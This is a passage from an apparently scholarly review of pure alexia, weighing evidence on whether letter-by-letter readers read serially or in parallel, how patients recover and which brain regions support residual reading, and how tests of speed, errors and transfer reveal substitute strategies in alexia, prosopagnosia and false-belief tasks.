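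Effects of frequency and meaning are weaker evidence against serial spelling than they seem, because a reader who takes letters strictly one at a time can still be faster on common words. Most people who heard "e, l, e, p, h" spelled aloud would guess "elephant" before the end, and they would be slower to guess a rare word. Johnson and Rayner found in 2007 that a helpful sentence mainly sped up their patient's reading of the last letters in a word, as we would expect if the patient guessed more as letters accumulated. The interactive account also explains this finding, so telling the two accounts apart requires an effect that depends on the reader using several letters at the same time.

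### Confusable letters

Daniel Fiset, Martin Arguin and their colleagues thought they had found such an effect in 2005. A letter's confusability is how much it looks like other letters in the alphabet. Researchers usually measure it by showing people letters that are blurred or flashed very briefly and counting the mistakes. In an ordinary list of words, the summed confusability of a word's letters tends to rise with the word's length.

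The researchers separated word length from total letter confusability by choosing short words with more confusable letters and long words with more distinctive ones. For example, using invented numbers, a four-letter word whose letters have an average confusability of 0.6 has a total of 2.4, as does a six-letter word whose letters average 0.4. When the lists were matched this way, the word-length effect disappeared in seven letter-by-letter readers. If patients were reading one letter after another, we might expect six letters to take longer than four, however distinctive they were.

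Chang, Furber and Welbourne (2012), in *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition*, explain how a defender of serial reading could reply. Perhaps patients do read one letter at a time but spend longer on confusable ones. Suppose each letter costs a fixed time b, plus an extra time k for each unit of its confusability. A word with n letters and total confusability S then takes

T = a + bn + kS.

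When S is the same for short and long words, the term bn remains, so the word-length effect can vanish only if b is close to zero. A perfectly distinctive letter would then add almost no reading time. This seems unlikely if the patient has to move the eyes or attention to every letter, though a small b could be hard to detect when reading times are slow and variable. Fiset's team also asked the patients to identify individual letters, both alone and within words. Confusability did not affect their performance, although it should have if confusable letters simply took longer to identify one by one.

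Researchers concluded in 2005 that patients still process letters in parallel (several at once) but cannot separate similar ones well enough. Fiset, Gosselin and colleagues (2006) restated the idea. *Parallel processing blocked by letter similarity in letter by letter dyslexia* (2007) reports further evidence from three patients. They read words with many neighbours faster, but only if the letters were easy to tell apart. A word's neighbours are words that differ from it by one letter, as "cot" and "bat" differ from "cat". The paper argues that neighbours can help only when a reader processes letters in parallel, so confusable letters seem to have blocked parallel processing in these patients.

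Fiset and colleagues accepted that patients also read serially. On their account, a patient first tries to take in all the letters together, as a healthy reader does, and then turns to them one at a time if the result is too uncertain. The first attempt may succeed for a word made of distinctive letters, while a word whose letters are easily confused may require the slower procedure. The same patient could therefore use different steps to read two words of the same length.

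Chang and colleagues tested a related idea with a network trained to identify images of single letters. For each word, they added up the network's errors on its letters. This sum predicted the patients' reading times better than word length did, and accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in those times. The result supports the view that the patients have a visual problem with letters. It helps less in deciding between parallel and serial reading, because the network processed one letter at a time and the researchers, not the network, combined the errors.

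Eye-movement studies since 2005 are harder to reconcile with a purely parallel account, because patients who look at every letter at least once, and sometimes twice, are at least gathering information in sequence. Matching words for confusability is also difficult in practice because the values depend on the font and on how experimenters degrade the letters. Chang and colleagues had to set the amount of visual noise separately for each of five fonts, and two lists that match in one font may not match in another. The disappearing length effect is therefore strong evidence that length does not directly cause patients' slowness, but it does not show that they never read letter by letter.

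### Reading words too brief to name

Some patients can make correct judgements about the meaning of words shown too briefly for them to name, as Tim Shallice and Eleanor Saffran reported in 1986 and Branch Coslett and Saffran in 1989. A patient might be unable to say "beaver", for example, but still classify it as an animal more often than chance would predict. Researchers call this covert reading. A patient who relied entirely on spelling could not do this, because the word disappears before the spelling is complete. The word-length effect is also often absent in these tasks, which suggests that the patients are not working through the letters in order.

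A subtler form of covert reading appears in the word-superiority effect. Healthy people identify a letter more accurately in a word than in a random string, because they can use their knowledge of the word. A letter-by-letter reader known as JV showed the effect when choosing which of two letters had been in a brief display, but the advantage was much weaker when he had to name all the letters. His knowledge of spelling seems to have been active, but not strongly enough to produce a full answer.

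Coslett and colleagues reported in 1993 that instructions can change covert reading. Their patient judged briefly shown words better when he tried to respond to the whole word than when he tried to identify its letters. The damage was the same under both instructions, so the difference must have come from his strategy. Letter-by-letter reading may therefore compensate for a lost ability but also hide a surviving one, which a tester could miss by letting patients use their preferred strategy.

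This makes a patient's failure to show covert reading hard to interpret. DS, the patient in the 1990 study by Behrmann, Black and Bub, saw words for three seconds and had to judge whether they related to work or leisure, were pleasant or unpleasant, or named an animal or an object. She did no better than chance on the 118 words she could not identify. But she had been told to name each word if she could, and to judge or guess only if she could not. Three seconds gave her time to start reading letter by letter, and if she was like Coslett's patient, trying to name the word could have suppressed any covert reading.

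Coslett and Saffran suggested that the right hemisphere supports covert reading, and *The pathophysiology of letter by letter reading* proposes that patients identify letters there even when they read aloud. A patient can have partial access to a whole word and still name it only by identifying its letters one by one, which is what matters for the dispute about strategy.

### A year after the stroke

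None of this shows whether a letter-by-letter reader who improves is regaining the old process or just getting better at the new one. To find out, Behrmann, Black and Bub spent a year following DS, a 32-year-old nurse who had a stroke in the left occipital lobe in November 1986. In the first week she named every letter aloud before saying the word. She had little trouble with single letters, identifying 58 out of 60 at the shortest exposure the screen could produce, but had more difficulty when two or three letters appeared briefly together.

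DS stopped spelling aloud after the first week. Over the following sessions she read 92 to 100 per cent of words correctly and became much faster, especially in the first 20 to 30 weeks. By week 51 she needed 0.90 seconds for a three-letter word, 1.14 for a five-letter word and 1.44 for a seven-letter word. A healthy woman of the same age and education needed just under 0.6 seconds at every length. Five patients with similar lesions but no alexia took 0.86 seconds for three letters, almost the same as DS, but only 0.95 for seven, about half a second less than she did.

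The paper gives DS's word-length effect at this point as 273 ms per letter, but her average reading time rose by 546 ms between three-letter and seven-letter words, which is about 136 ms for each of the four extra letters. The published figure appears to be the increase for every two letters, and the paper's figure of 1.2 seconds per letter in the first week may be too high for the same reason. An effect of 136 ms is below the 160 ms that some specialists require for a diagnosis of pure alexia. Bormann and colleagues also mention a later report in which DS's effect was only 108 ms. A neurologist who met DS a year after the stroke might have attributed her slow reading to her loss of vision on the right.

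To see whether normal word recognition had returned, the researchers tested for the word-superiority effect. They showed DS four-letter words and word-like nonsense strings for 150 ms each and asked her to name as many letters as she could. In an earlier study, healthy readers had reported all four letters more often for words than for nonsense, by 35 percentage points. DS reported all four for 43 per cent of words and 39.5 per cent of nonsense strings, which is not a reliable difference. The researchers concluded that she had become more efficient at letter-by-letter reading but had not regained rapid access to whole words.

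DS's letter processing had probably improved too. In the first week she needed 450 ms to get 70 per cent of the letters right in nonsense strings, even when choosing between only two possibilities. A year later she reached the same level in 150 ms on a harder task. The researchers suggest that practice could explain this, but the process that takes in letters could also have partly recovered. The word-superiority test cannot distinguish these explanations because it measures only whether knowledge of words is helping. DS may have improved through both practice and recovery, at different stages of reading.

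### Following the eyes of a recovering reader

Ablinger, Huber and colleagues (2012) looked more closely at the strategy itself in *Recovery in a letter-by-letter reader*. Their patient FH, a German engineer, had a series of strokes at 46. He also had aphasia and made spelling errors, so his alexia was not strictly pure, but he had the same slow reading and large word-length effect. The researchers tested him 15 and 30 months after the strokes, using 160 words of five to eight letters.

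FH sounded out 149 of the words at 15 months but only 15 at 30 months. He read 140 words correctly the first time and 151 the second. The average time he spent looking at a word fell from 9.0 to 5.2 seconds, and the word-length effect fell from 1,657 to 485 ms per letter, compared with 37 ms in healthy readers. An examiner who relied on what FH said aloud would have heard him go from sounding out letters to pausing and then saying a word, and could easily have thought that he had abandoned his old strategy.

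The researchers compared FH's eye movements with those expected from several possible reading strategies. If he was reading one letter at a time from left to right, his eyes should move steadily to the right and occasionally jump back to the beginning of the word to start again. If he was building up small groups of letters, his eyes should make many short movements back and forth. If he had returned to whole-word reading, they should land closer to the middle of the word, where healthy readers tend to look. If he was guessing, he should often stop early and make errors that looked like the target word.

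FH's gaze moved gradually from the first letters to the last at both 15 and 30 months, and more regularly at 30. More than a third of his saccades within words went backwards, compared with 11 per cent in healthy readers, and most of these went back only one or two letters. Long jumps back towards the beginning were rare at 15 months and had almost disappeared by 30. Ablinger and colleagues concluded that FH was assembling words from clusters of letters and had refined this strategy instead of returning to normal reading.

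The evidence that FH had not returned to normal reading is strong, but the evidence that he read letters in clusters is less direct. An eye tracker records where a person looks, not how many letters they identify there. At 30 months FH still made almost 14 fixations on an eight-letter word, and he could have been identifying letters one by one and combining them into groups in memory. In either case, his procedure was less orderly than the phrase "letter-by-letter" suggests.

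Ablinger and colleagues also suggest that getting better at the substitute strategy may make normal reading harder to recover, much as stroke patients who rely on the good arm may recover less use of the weak one. This remains a possibility, because they studied only one patient and had no comparison with someone who avoided the strategy. FH also had seven weeks of language therapy at each of his three admissions, so it is difficult to say how much of the change would have happened without it.

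### How far the length effect proves a serial strategy

If a person reads a word one letter at a time and needs the same time for every letter, reading time plotted against word length forms a straight line. A parallel process can produce the same line, as the psychologist James Townsend showed in the 1970s, so the line alone does not reveal the reader's strategy. Suppose a reader works on all the letters at once but has a limited capacity, enough to finish one letter per second on average. When one letter is finished, its share of the capacity goes to the remaining letters, so the next one also takes a second on average. A word of n letters therefore takes n seconds on average, the same as if the reader had spent one second on each letter in turn.

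Length effects can also arise in less artificial ways in models of reading. *"Serial" effects in parallel models of reading* (Chang, Furber and Welbourne, 2012) describes a network that received the image of a whole word and had no serial step. Length affected its responses to nonsense words more than its responses to real words, as it does in healthy people, provided that the network could develop its own way of representing spelling. The model was meant to explain healthy reading, in which length effects are measured in milliseconds, so the result does not show that a parallel system could produce the delays of several seconds found in some patients.

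Healthy adults also slow down more on long words than on short ones when the print is faint, arranged vertically or has its letters spaced out, because the task is harder. Chang and colleagues think that many such effects come from visual difficulty within the ordinary reading system, but they accept that very unfamiliar displays, such as mirror writing, may make people adopt a different, sequential strategy. Difficulty can therefore slow the ordinary reading process, prompt a different strategy, or do both.

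The size of the word-length effect limits how a patient could be reading. A fixation in normal reading usually lasts 200 to 250 ms, and FH's fixations lasted about 400 ms. An effect of a second or more per letter leaves time for at least one extra fixation on each letter, and eye tracking shows that many patients do make them. When such a patient also names the letters aloud, part of the process is almost certainly serial. DS's effect, however, was 136 ms per letter, which is too short for a normal fixation on every additional letter. She might have been moving her attention along the word without moving her eyes, or taking in several letters together but slowly. Her lack of a word-superiority effect favours some kind of piecemeal reading, whereas the length effect alone would fit both explanations.

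A large word-length effect is therefore good evidence that a patient can no longer recognize whole words rapidly, even if every answer is correct. It is much weaker evidence about how the patient now reads. The best current interpretation is that many patients begin with a degraded form of ordinary parallel reading and add serial steps when it fails, and that the balance varies with the patient, the word and the stage of recovery.

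## Which brain regions support reading after the damage

People with pure alexia who can still read, however slowly, may be using a surviving part of the left ventral occipitotemporal cortex, the matching region on the right, or a pathway elsewhere in the left hemisphere that bypasses the damage. There is some evidence for each, and the region or pathway used probably differs between patients and even between long and short words.

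### A second haemorrhage

Bartolomeo, Bachoud Lévi and colleagues (1998), in *Disruption of residual reading capacity in a pure alexic patient*, describe a 74-year-old woman who became a letter-by-letter reader after a haemorrhage in the left occipitotemporal region. Seven months later she had a second haemorrhage in the corresponding region on the right. Her remaining reading ability then became much worse, and she was slower and less accurate with both words and single letters.

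Cohen, Martinaud and colleagues (*Visual Word Recognition in the Left and Right Hemispheres*, 2003) point out that damage to the right occipitotemporal region does not cause alexia by itself. Fluent reading therefore does not require this region, but the woman apparently needed it once she had lost the left one. Her trouble with single letters suggests that her right hemisphere had been identifying them.

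The woman might instead have read worse because her vision was worse. Damage at the back of the right hemisphere can impair vision in the left half of the visual field, which may be the better half for someone with pure alexia. Temporary disruption avoids some of the problems of a second lesion, because researchers can compare the patient's reading with and without the disruption. *The pathophysiology of letter by letter reading* cites a 1994 experiment by Coslett and Monsul in which magnetic stimulation over the right hemisphere interfered with a patient's remaining reading. Both results suggest that the right hemisphere contributes to reading, but neither shows whether it began to do so only after the first lesion.

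### Letters on the right, words on the left

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which indicate where the brain is more active. When Cohen and colleagues scanned healthy people, letters activated the occipitotemporal region on both sides, but only the left side responded more to letters than to chequerboards. In patient F, who read letter by letter after a stroke, the right side also responded more to letters. However, F still had some activity near the usual site of the visual word form area, so a surviving pathway on the left could have supported F's reading.

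The same group then studied CZ, a 19-year-old student whose surgeons had removed a tumour and most of her left occipital lobe. The operation left the visual word form area in place but cut the fibres that bring it visual information. The researchers tested and scanned CZ only after the operation, so they had to use nine healthy people as a guide to how her brain had responded before.

Six months after surgery, CZ read 79 nouns without a mistake but took an average of 8.2 seconds per word. Each additional letter added 1,181 ms to her reading time, and this word-length effect fell to 431 ms five months later. A story of about 15 lines, which healthy readers finish in about 35 seconds, took her more than 11 minutes at the first test and seven minutes at the second.

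Letters activated CZ's right occipitotemporal cortex about three times as strongly as the left, whereas the two sides respond about equally in healthy people. As in F, the right side responded more to letters than to chequerboards. Real words also produced more activity than consonant strings in Broca's area and other, mostly left-sided regions that help people hold words and letters in mind. CZ could recognise a consonant string at a glance, so she had to read letter by letter only for real words.

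The researchers propose that CZ's right hemisphere identified the letters and passed them one at a time to the left, which kept them in verbal working memory until she recognised the word. If so, her reading combined takeover with strategy substitution. The right hemisphere took over identifying letters, probably without changing much, since it responds to letters in healthy people too. The substituted strategy was to hold the letters in memory and assemble them, which fluent readers do not need to do for familiar words.

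The substitute was also imperfect. CZ took almost two seconds to name a single letter, and when she saw a capital and a lowercase letter together for a fifth of a second, she often could not tell whether they were the same letter.

### Why activity does not show that a region is necessary

CZ's visual word form area was active during reading, even though it no longer received visual information. The researchers concluded that it played no causal role, because CZ read just like patients in whom the area had been destroyed. They think signals from other regions activated it, as can happen when healthy people think about the spelling of a spoken word. Patients' reading speeds vary so much, however, that a small contribution from the area would be hard to notice in this comparison. Still, a region may be active during reading only because it receives signals from the regions that support reading.

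Low activity is also hard to interpret. In *Lesion-based evidence that top-down connections from the language network*, Dyslin, DeMarco and colleagues (2025) scanned 30 people whose strokes had spared the visual word form area. The back part of the area was less active than in healthy people, perhaps because it had lost support from damaged language regions. Five other people with damage to the area itself showed less activity on the left and more on the right than either group. That result is preliminary, but it fits what happened in F and CZ.

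Patients also find reading much harder than the healthy people they are compared with. Someone who struggles with a word for four seconds looks at it for longer, pays more attention and is more likely to get it wrong, and any of these can change the scan. CZ saw a new word every 2.5 seconds and was not always sure she had identified it, and the researchers could not check because she read silently. The extra activity in Broca's area could have come from assembling letters, struggling to keep up, or both.

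Researchers try to match patients and healthy people on performance by choosing a task that both can do and analysing only the correct answers. Any remaining differences in brain activity cannot come from one group's mistakes, but they can still come from slower reading or a different strategy. If patients can manage only short, common words, matching may also exclude the words for which they most need to compensate for the damage.

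### Patient AH

Seghier, Neufeld and colleagues (2012), in *Reading without the left ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, faced this problem with AH, a 49-year-old woman who had lost a golf-ball-sized volume of tissue from the left occipitotemporal region. Almost four years later, she made only six errors on 160 words. She needed about one second to read a three-letter word and about 280 ms for each additional letter, and she often named letters before saying the word. The researchers first tried scanning her while she read longer words and made-up ones, but she made too many mistakes for them to interpret the results.

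The next trials used common object names of three to six letters. AH saw three words at a time and had 4.5 seconds to read them in a whisper. She read 71.9 per cent of the words correctly. A trial counted as correct only if she got all three words right, which she did in 15 of 32 trials.

The researchers hoped that the time limit would discourage letter-by-letter reading, and recordings confirmed that AH did not spell aloud, but she could have been spelling silently. The names came from a set that averaged 4.5 letters per name. At her usual speed, AH would have needed about 1.4 seconds to read a word of that length, which is almost exactly what the scanner task allowed. This estimate is rough because it ignores the time she spent speaking, but it means that the time limit did not rule out letter-by-letter reading.

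To find out how visual information reached the regions that control speech, the researchers used dynamic causal modelling. This method compares models of how brain regions influence one another, favouring those that predict the scan data well without being too complicated. They compared 124 possible sets of connections between the five left-hemisphere regions that were more active in AH than in 29 healthy readers. In the best model, information from the left occipital cortex reached the motor and premotor cortex through two regions of the temporal lobe: the superior temporal sulcus, a groove along the side of the lobe, and a region that helps people monitor their own speech. Adding connections to the damaged occipitotemporal region made the model worse.

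The connections through the superior temporal sulcus were stronger in AH than in the healthy readers, who used them alongside the usual pathway through the left occipitotemporal region. Healthy readers who relied less on the usual pathway tended to rely more on the other. One 24-year-old woman had a very weak connection to the occipitotemporal region and a strong one to the superior temporal sulcus, yet she performed at ceiling on the tasks.

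The evidence is less specific to reading than this description suggests. The researchers averaged AH's connection strengths over reading words, naming pictures and saying "1, 2, 3" in response to meaningless shapes, and they did not find reliable differences between these tasks in AH alone. Their model shows that the pathway was active when she looked at something and spoke, but the evidence that reading affects it comes mainly from the healthy group.

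### A new strategy or a normal alternative pathway?

Seghier and colleagues favour the view that AH was relying more on a pathway that healthy readers also have. This explains why she could still read short words fairly quickly. She also read three-quarters of a set of irregularly spelled words, such as "debt" and "folk", so she was not just turning letters into sounds by rule. The researchers think the superior temporal sulcus helps connect a word's meaning with its sound. Kim, Staples and colleagues (2026) describe supporting evidence from their group's earlier work, in which damage to this region reduced the influence of meaning on reading aloud.

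But healthy people who relied on this pathway read quickly, whereas AH slowed down with every extra letter. Seghier and colleagues suggest that even weak activity in the occipitotemporal region may help healthy readers, or that AH's lesion had also damaged other nearby connections.

Using a normal alternative pathway is compatible with strategy substitution, because one pathway can serve more than one strategy. AH might recognise a short word at a glance or work out its letters before saying it, and both methods could use the superior temporal sulcus. Each fMRI image took 3.6 seconds, too long to separate the steps in reading a single word. AH was probably using a normal alternative pathway and also working through the letters one by one to some extent, which would be strategy substitution for words that she once read at a glance.

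The scans also do not show that AH needed the superior temporal sulcus to read. To show that, researchers would have to disrupt it and see whether her reading got worse, as it did in the patient with two haemorrhages when the right hemisphere was disrupted.

### Why the scans disagree

The right hemisphere seemed essential for reading in CZ, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that it contributed in AH. The two studies differed in several ways that could explain the different results.

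| | CZ | AH |
|---|---|---|
| Visual word form area | In place but cut off from visual input | Inactive after extensive damage to the region |
| Time since the damage | 6 to 12 months | Nearly 4 years |
| Word-length effect around the time of the scan | 431 ms per letter | About 280 ms per letter |
| Words in the scanner | Three to nine letters, read silently | Three to six letters, read aloud |
| Time per word | 2.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
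| Check on accuracy | None | Only correct trials analysed |

The choice of words may matter most. CZ had to read long words, which relies heavily on letter identification, while AH read short ones under conditions meant to discourage spelling. Seghier and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test the right hemisphere as thoroughly as the left, and that the right hemisphere may have helped AH in the first year after her stroke.

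Other scans also show that the regions active after damage depend on both the patient and the task. *Neural Bases of Language Recovery After Stroke Can Only Be Fully Understood* (2025) describes a man who read fluently and without errors three years after a massive left-hemisphere stroke. A reading task activated only the right side of his fusiform cortex, part of the occipitotemporal region. A woman in the same paper showed activity only in the left occipital cortex while spelling, but in both hemispheres while reading on the same day. A scan during one task therefore doesn't reliably show which regions a patient uses for another.

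There are also very few scans to compare. *Potential Locations for Noninvasive Brain Stimulation in Treating Poststroke Deficits* (2026) searched for imaging studies of stroke patients and found 83 usable studies of aphasia but only four of alexia.

### What changes with practice

If the brain regions that support reading depend on how a patient reads, training a different method should change the pattern of activity. Woodhead, Penny and colleagues (2013), in *Reading therapy strengthens top–down connectivity in patients with pure alexia*, gave nine patients a computer program to retrain whole-word reading. It showed each word for half a second, too briefly for most of them to spell it out, while playing the spoken word. The patients practised 500 words for six weeks, and the researchers left another 500 unpractised for comparison.

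After the training, the patients read the practised words 149 ms faster on average, and the word-length effect for those words shrank. They did not read other words or continuous text reliably faster, and the gain had disappeared two to four weeks later.

Eight of the patients also had magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Practised words produced stronger connections than unpractised words in both directions between the left occipital cortex and the surviving occipitotemporal cortex. Feedback from the left frontal lobe was also stronger, while several connections involving the right hemisphere were weaker. We might expect this if training had shifted some of the processing back to the original region.

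The researchers scanned the patients only after the training, so they compared practised and unpractised words rather than the same brain before and after. This kept lesion, age and general reading ability constant. But the patients read the practised words faster, so easier reading might have caused the stronger connections rather than the reverse. The finding also might not apply to someone like AH, since none of these patients had lost the whole region. Most had fairly mild alexia, and five had word-length effects below the 160 ms diagnostic cut-off.

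*Brain mechanisms of recovery from pure alexia* (2016) followed one patient, a neuroscientist, through nine fMRI sessions over two years. According to the Paris Brain Institute's *Neural connections to compensate pure alexia* (2016), activity increased in visual areas behind the lesion and in the right hemisphere, both during reading and when the patient looked at other kinds of images. Communication between these areas and the language areas also increased, but only during reading. By the end, the patient read faster but still letter by letter.

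### Removing or silencing the region in a fluent reader

Surgery for epilepsy lets researchers compare the same person before and after damage. One patient in France read normally before surgery, and scans showed separate areas that responded to words, faces, houses and tools. Surgeons removed a small part of the cortex that responded to words. Afterwards the patient had trouble reading, and only the response to words had disappeared from the scan. Six months later the patient still needed about 100 ms more for each additional letter, as Scientific American reported in *Controversial Theory Linking Reading Ability to Specific Brain Region Gets a Boost*. These results are strong evidence that the patient had needed the region for fluent reading, but they do not show which tissue supported the slower reading afterwards.

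Electrical stimulation can disrupt the left occipitotemporal cortex for a few seconds, before the brain has time to reorganise or the person to practise. Marchive, Angelini and colleagues (2025), in *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia*, tested SV, a 38-year-old woman who had electrodes in her brain as part of her epilepsy treatment. When they stimulated one site in this region, her reading accuracy for words fell from 96.3 to 58 per cent, but she could still write, name objects and read numbers. Stimulating other sites in the region did not affect her reading.

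When SV could not read a word, the researchers asked her to read its letters, and she succeeded with six words out of seven. She had never had to read this way, so at least part of what letter-by-letter readers do must be available before any recovery or practice. But the ability was fragile, and when single letters appeared in quick succession, her accuracy fell from 98 per cent before stimulation to 32 per cent during it.

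Naming the letters did not enable SV to identify the word. "I can read the letters, but I can't make out the word," she said. Established letter-by-letter readers can usually identify a word from its letters, perhaps because they have learned to through practice. The stimulation may also have interfered with this step, since responses to words weakened at 11 of the 32 other recording sites the researchers checked. SV had at most ten seconds at a time to try a method of reading that patients take months to master.

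## Tests of speed, errors and transfer

Brain scans left it unclear whether AH recognised short words at a glance or silently worked through their letters. Behavioural tests can help settle such questions, because two methods that give the same answers on one test may still differ in speed, in the errors they produce, or in how well they work when the task changes. A tester can look for these differences without stopping the patient from using the suspected substitute method.

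In each test, the tester predicts how the patient would perform with the original process and with the substitute, then finds a condition in which the predictions differ. A result that fits the substitute is weak evidence for it if another explanation also fits. The most common alternative is that the patient still uses the original process, but the damage has weakened it.

### Two readers with the same score

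Two hypothetical readers, A and B, both read 98 per cent of words correctly when they have unlimited time. Reader A needs 500 ms plus 30 ms per letter to read a word, and reader B needs 200 ms plus 280 ms per letter. If the tester allows only 1.5 seconds per word, reader A can read words of up to 33 letters, which covers practically all of English. Reader B can read words of up to four letters, because a five-letter word takes 1.6 seconds.

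If the test has equal numbers of words of each length from three to eight letters, reader A still scores 98 per cent. Reader B finishes only the three-letter and four-letter words and scores about 33 per cent. On a list of only short words, the two would tie again.

Reader B's times resemble those of letter-by-letter readers, but failing a time limit does not show that someone has changed method. Reader C in the table below uses the same method as A but takes two and a half times as long at every stage. Reader D also uses A's method but takes an extra 900 ms to start speaking.

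| Reader | Three letters | Five letters | Eight letters | Longest word in 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 590 ms | 650 ms | 740 ms | 33 letters |
| B | 1,040 ms | 1,600 ms | 2,440 ms | 4 letters |
| C | 1,475 ms | 1,625 ms | 1,850 ms | 3 letters |
| D | 1,490 ms | 1,550 ms | 1,640 ms | 3 letters |

C and D do worse than B under the time limit, although neither has changed method. The three can be told apart by how much they slow on longer words. Between three letters and eight, B slows by 1,400 ms, C by 375 ms and D by 150 ms, the same as A. Five-letter words alone would not distinguish B, C and D, since all three take about 1.6 seconds. Timing people on easy and hard items is therefore more informative than setting a limit and counting the failures.

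General slowing cannot explain reader B's times. It would multiply the starting time and the time per letter by the same factor, as it does for C, but B needs more than nine times as long per letter as A and has a shorter starting time than A. The starting time is extrapolated to a word of zero letters, so this comparison assumes that reading time rises in a straight line with word length. A weakness in one part of ordinary reading is harder to exclude, because a reader who takes in all the letters together can also take longer with each extra letter.

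Caution can also make a patient slow. Someone who has made embarrassing mistakes since a stroke may check every answer before giving it, and harder items may need more checking. The tester can ask the patient to answer faster. If accuracy hardly falls, the patient was probably being careful. If it falls sharply on long words, the patient needed the extra time, but the result does not show how they used it.

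### Matching faces slowly

Prosopagnosia is the inability to recognise people by their faces. It can follow brain damage, and some people have it from childhood with no known damage. Clinicians often test for it with the Benton Facial Recognition Test. The person being tested sees a photograph of a face together with six others and picks out those of the same person. The photographs may differ in lighting or angle. They all stay in view, and there is traditionally no time limit.

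Some people with prosopagnosia score in the normal range on this test but take much longer than usual. They may be comparing the photographs piece by piece, first the hairlines and then the eyebrows, whereas most people take in each face as a whole. An examiner who records only the score would miss this difference.

In 2003, Duchaine and Weidenfeld removed most of the facial information from the photographs in a face recognition test, leaving little more than the hairline and eyebrows. Healthy people could still score in the normal range, so a normal score on the test does not require normal face recognition.

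This experiment shows that a substitute strategy is good enough to pass the test, but not that any particular patient uses it. The patients' slowness suggests that they do something unusual, but poor eyesight, caution or a weakened version of ordinary face perception could also slow them down. It would help to time the same patients as they match photographs of cars or houses. If they are equally slow, the delay probably has little to do with faces.

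The Benton test is still used despite this criticism, partly because it is quick, has simple instructions and is hard enough that few people get everything right. In 2018 Rossion and Michel presented a computerised version that also records response times. Simpler tests, in which people say whether two faces are the same or different, can be distorted by a bias towards one answer. White and colleagues reported in 2017 that people with lifelong prosopagnosia tended to answer "different", which raised their scores on the pairs that really did differ. Someone who always gave that answer would get all of those pairs right without looking at the faces, and the bias would show only in their scores on the matching pairs, which they would all get wrong.

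### Wrong answers that identify a shortcut

Errors are most informative when a test is designed so that each method of solving it produces a different error. Samson, Apperly and Humphreys (2007), in *Error analyses reveal contrasting deficits in "theory of mind"*, designed such a test for the ability to work out what someone else believes. Psychologists usually test this ability with a story about a false belief. For example, a boy sees a chocolate bar put in a cupboard and leaves the room, and then his mother moves it to the fridge. The person being tested has to say where the boy thinks it is. The usual test offers only the two locations as answers, so anyone who gets it wrong has to choose the real one, and every failure looks as if the person cannot set aside what they know.

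Samson and colleagues added a third answer choice. Participants watched videos in which they saw, through the window of a house, someone put an object into a familiar container, such as a pizza box, and then swap it for another object. A cartoon neighbour saw the first object go in and either watched the swap or walked away before it. Participants then chose which of three pictures in thought bubbles showed what the neighbour thought was in the box.

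People can answer by reasoning about what the neighbour has seen. They can also take one of two shortcuts, naming the object they know is in the box or naming what such a box normally contains. The table shows the answer each method produces, with wrong answers marked.

| Objects in the pizza box | Neighbour sees the swap? | Reasoning about belief | Own knowledge | Usual contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
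| Pizza, then passport | Yes | Passport | Passport | Pizza (wrong) |
| Passport, then scissors | Yes | Scissors | Scissors | Pizza (wrong) |
| Pizza, then passport | No | Pizza | Passport (wrong) | Pizza |
| Passport, then scissors | No | Passport | Scissors (wrong) | Pizza (wrong) |

Each shortcut gives the right answer in some conditions. The last row is the only one where all three methods give different answers, and the right answer there comes only from reasoning about belief.

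Two patients took the test. WBA, a 59-year-old man with a law degree, had damage to the right frontal lobe and part of the right temporal lobe. In earlier tests he had answered 11 of 12 false-belief questions correctly when his own knowledge did not interfere, but only one of 12 when it did. PF, a 56-year-old care worker, had damage around the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes. She had done badly even when she had little need to set her own knowledge aside.

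Each patient saw 32 videos in two blocks of 16. WBA was right every time the neighbour had seen the swap. When the neighbour had missed it, WBA was right on two trials out of 16, and on the other 14 he named the object that was really in the box. If he had been guessing, he would have chosen the usual contents on some of those 14 trials. Of eight healthy people, six made no errors and two made one each, and none wrongly chose the usual contents.

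PF made a different kind of error. In the first block she chose the usual contents on 11 of 16 trials. Seven of those answers were wrong. The other four were right because the neighbour had seen a pizza go into a pizza box and had missed the swap. Those four trials alone would have suggested that PF understood false beliefs perfectly. She made only one error of any other kind.

Samson and colleagues had predicted this pattern. PF was good at judging what another person could see, so they thought she might assume that someone who sees a pizza box thinks of pizza, without working out what that person had seen earlier. She would then be using a simpler method instead of reasoning about belief. But PF gave the usual contents about as often when the neighbour had left the window as when the neighbour was still there, which is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. She might have been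 imagining what the neighbour would see on coming back, or the look of the box might have distracted her. Young children make similar mistakes, such as insisting that a sponge painted to look like a rock really is a rock.

Other explanations fit less well. If PF had lost track of the objects, she should sometimes have chosen the one in the box at the end. If she had thought the question was about what such boxes normally contain, she should have answered that way from the start, but she gave a different, correct answer on the first trial.

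After a few minutes' break, PF made no errors in the second block, although nobody had given her feedback or changed the instructions. She evidently still knew how beliefs work but had not been using that knowledge, or had not been able to access it. Her total of 24 correct out of 32 trials was respectable but did not reflect her performance in either block. Samson and colleagues saw the same improvement when they later gave her other false-belief tasks, so a tester who stopped early would have wrongly concluded that she had lost the ability to reason about beliefs.

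WBA's errors are also weaker evidence of a new strategy than they seem. If people ordinarily think of what they themselves know and then set it aside, he may have been following the usual procedure without the second step. His wrong answers show that he relied on his own knowledge, but not whether he had adopted another method. The difference between the two patients' errors still matters for localization. On a test with two options, both patients would simply have failed, and a researcher might have assigned the same function to the right frontal lobe and the left temporo-parietal junction. Samson and colleagues suggest instead that the first region helps people hold back their own view and the second helps them attend to clues about someone else's. Both patients also did poorly on general tests of attention and control, so these functions may not be specific to thinking about other people.

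A test of this kind can detect only the substitute strategies that its designers thought of, and it works only if the patient makes mistakes. If a substitute strategy gives the right answer to every question in the ordinary version of a task, the tester has to change the task so that the strategy produces errors.

### Learning by habit

A transfer test changes the task so that the original process would still work but the suspected substitute would not. In 2005, Bayley, Frascino and Squire used one with two patients who had large lesions of the medial temporal lobes, the inner parts that include the hippocampus. Both patients could no longer form conscious memories of facts and events.

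The patients had to learn eight pairs of objects. On each trial they saw one pair and chose an object, and the same object in each pair was always correct. Healthy people memorise the correct objects and learn quickly. The patients improved over many weeks, though at the start of each session they could not describe the task, the instructions or the objects. They seem to have learned by habit, gradually becoming more likely to pick one object when a particular pair appeared. Researchers think such habits depend on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain.

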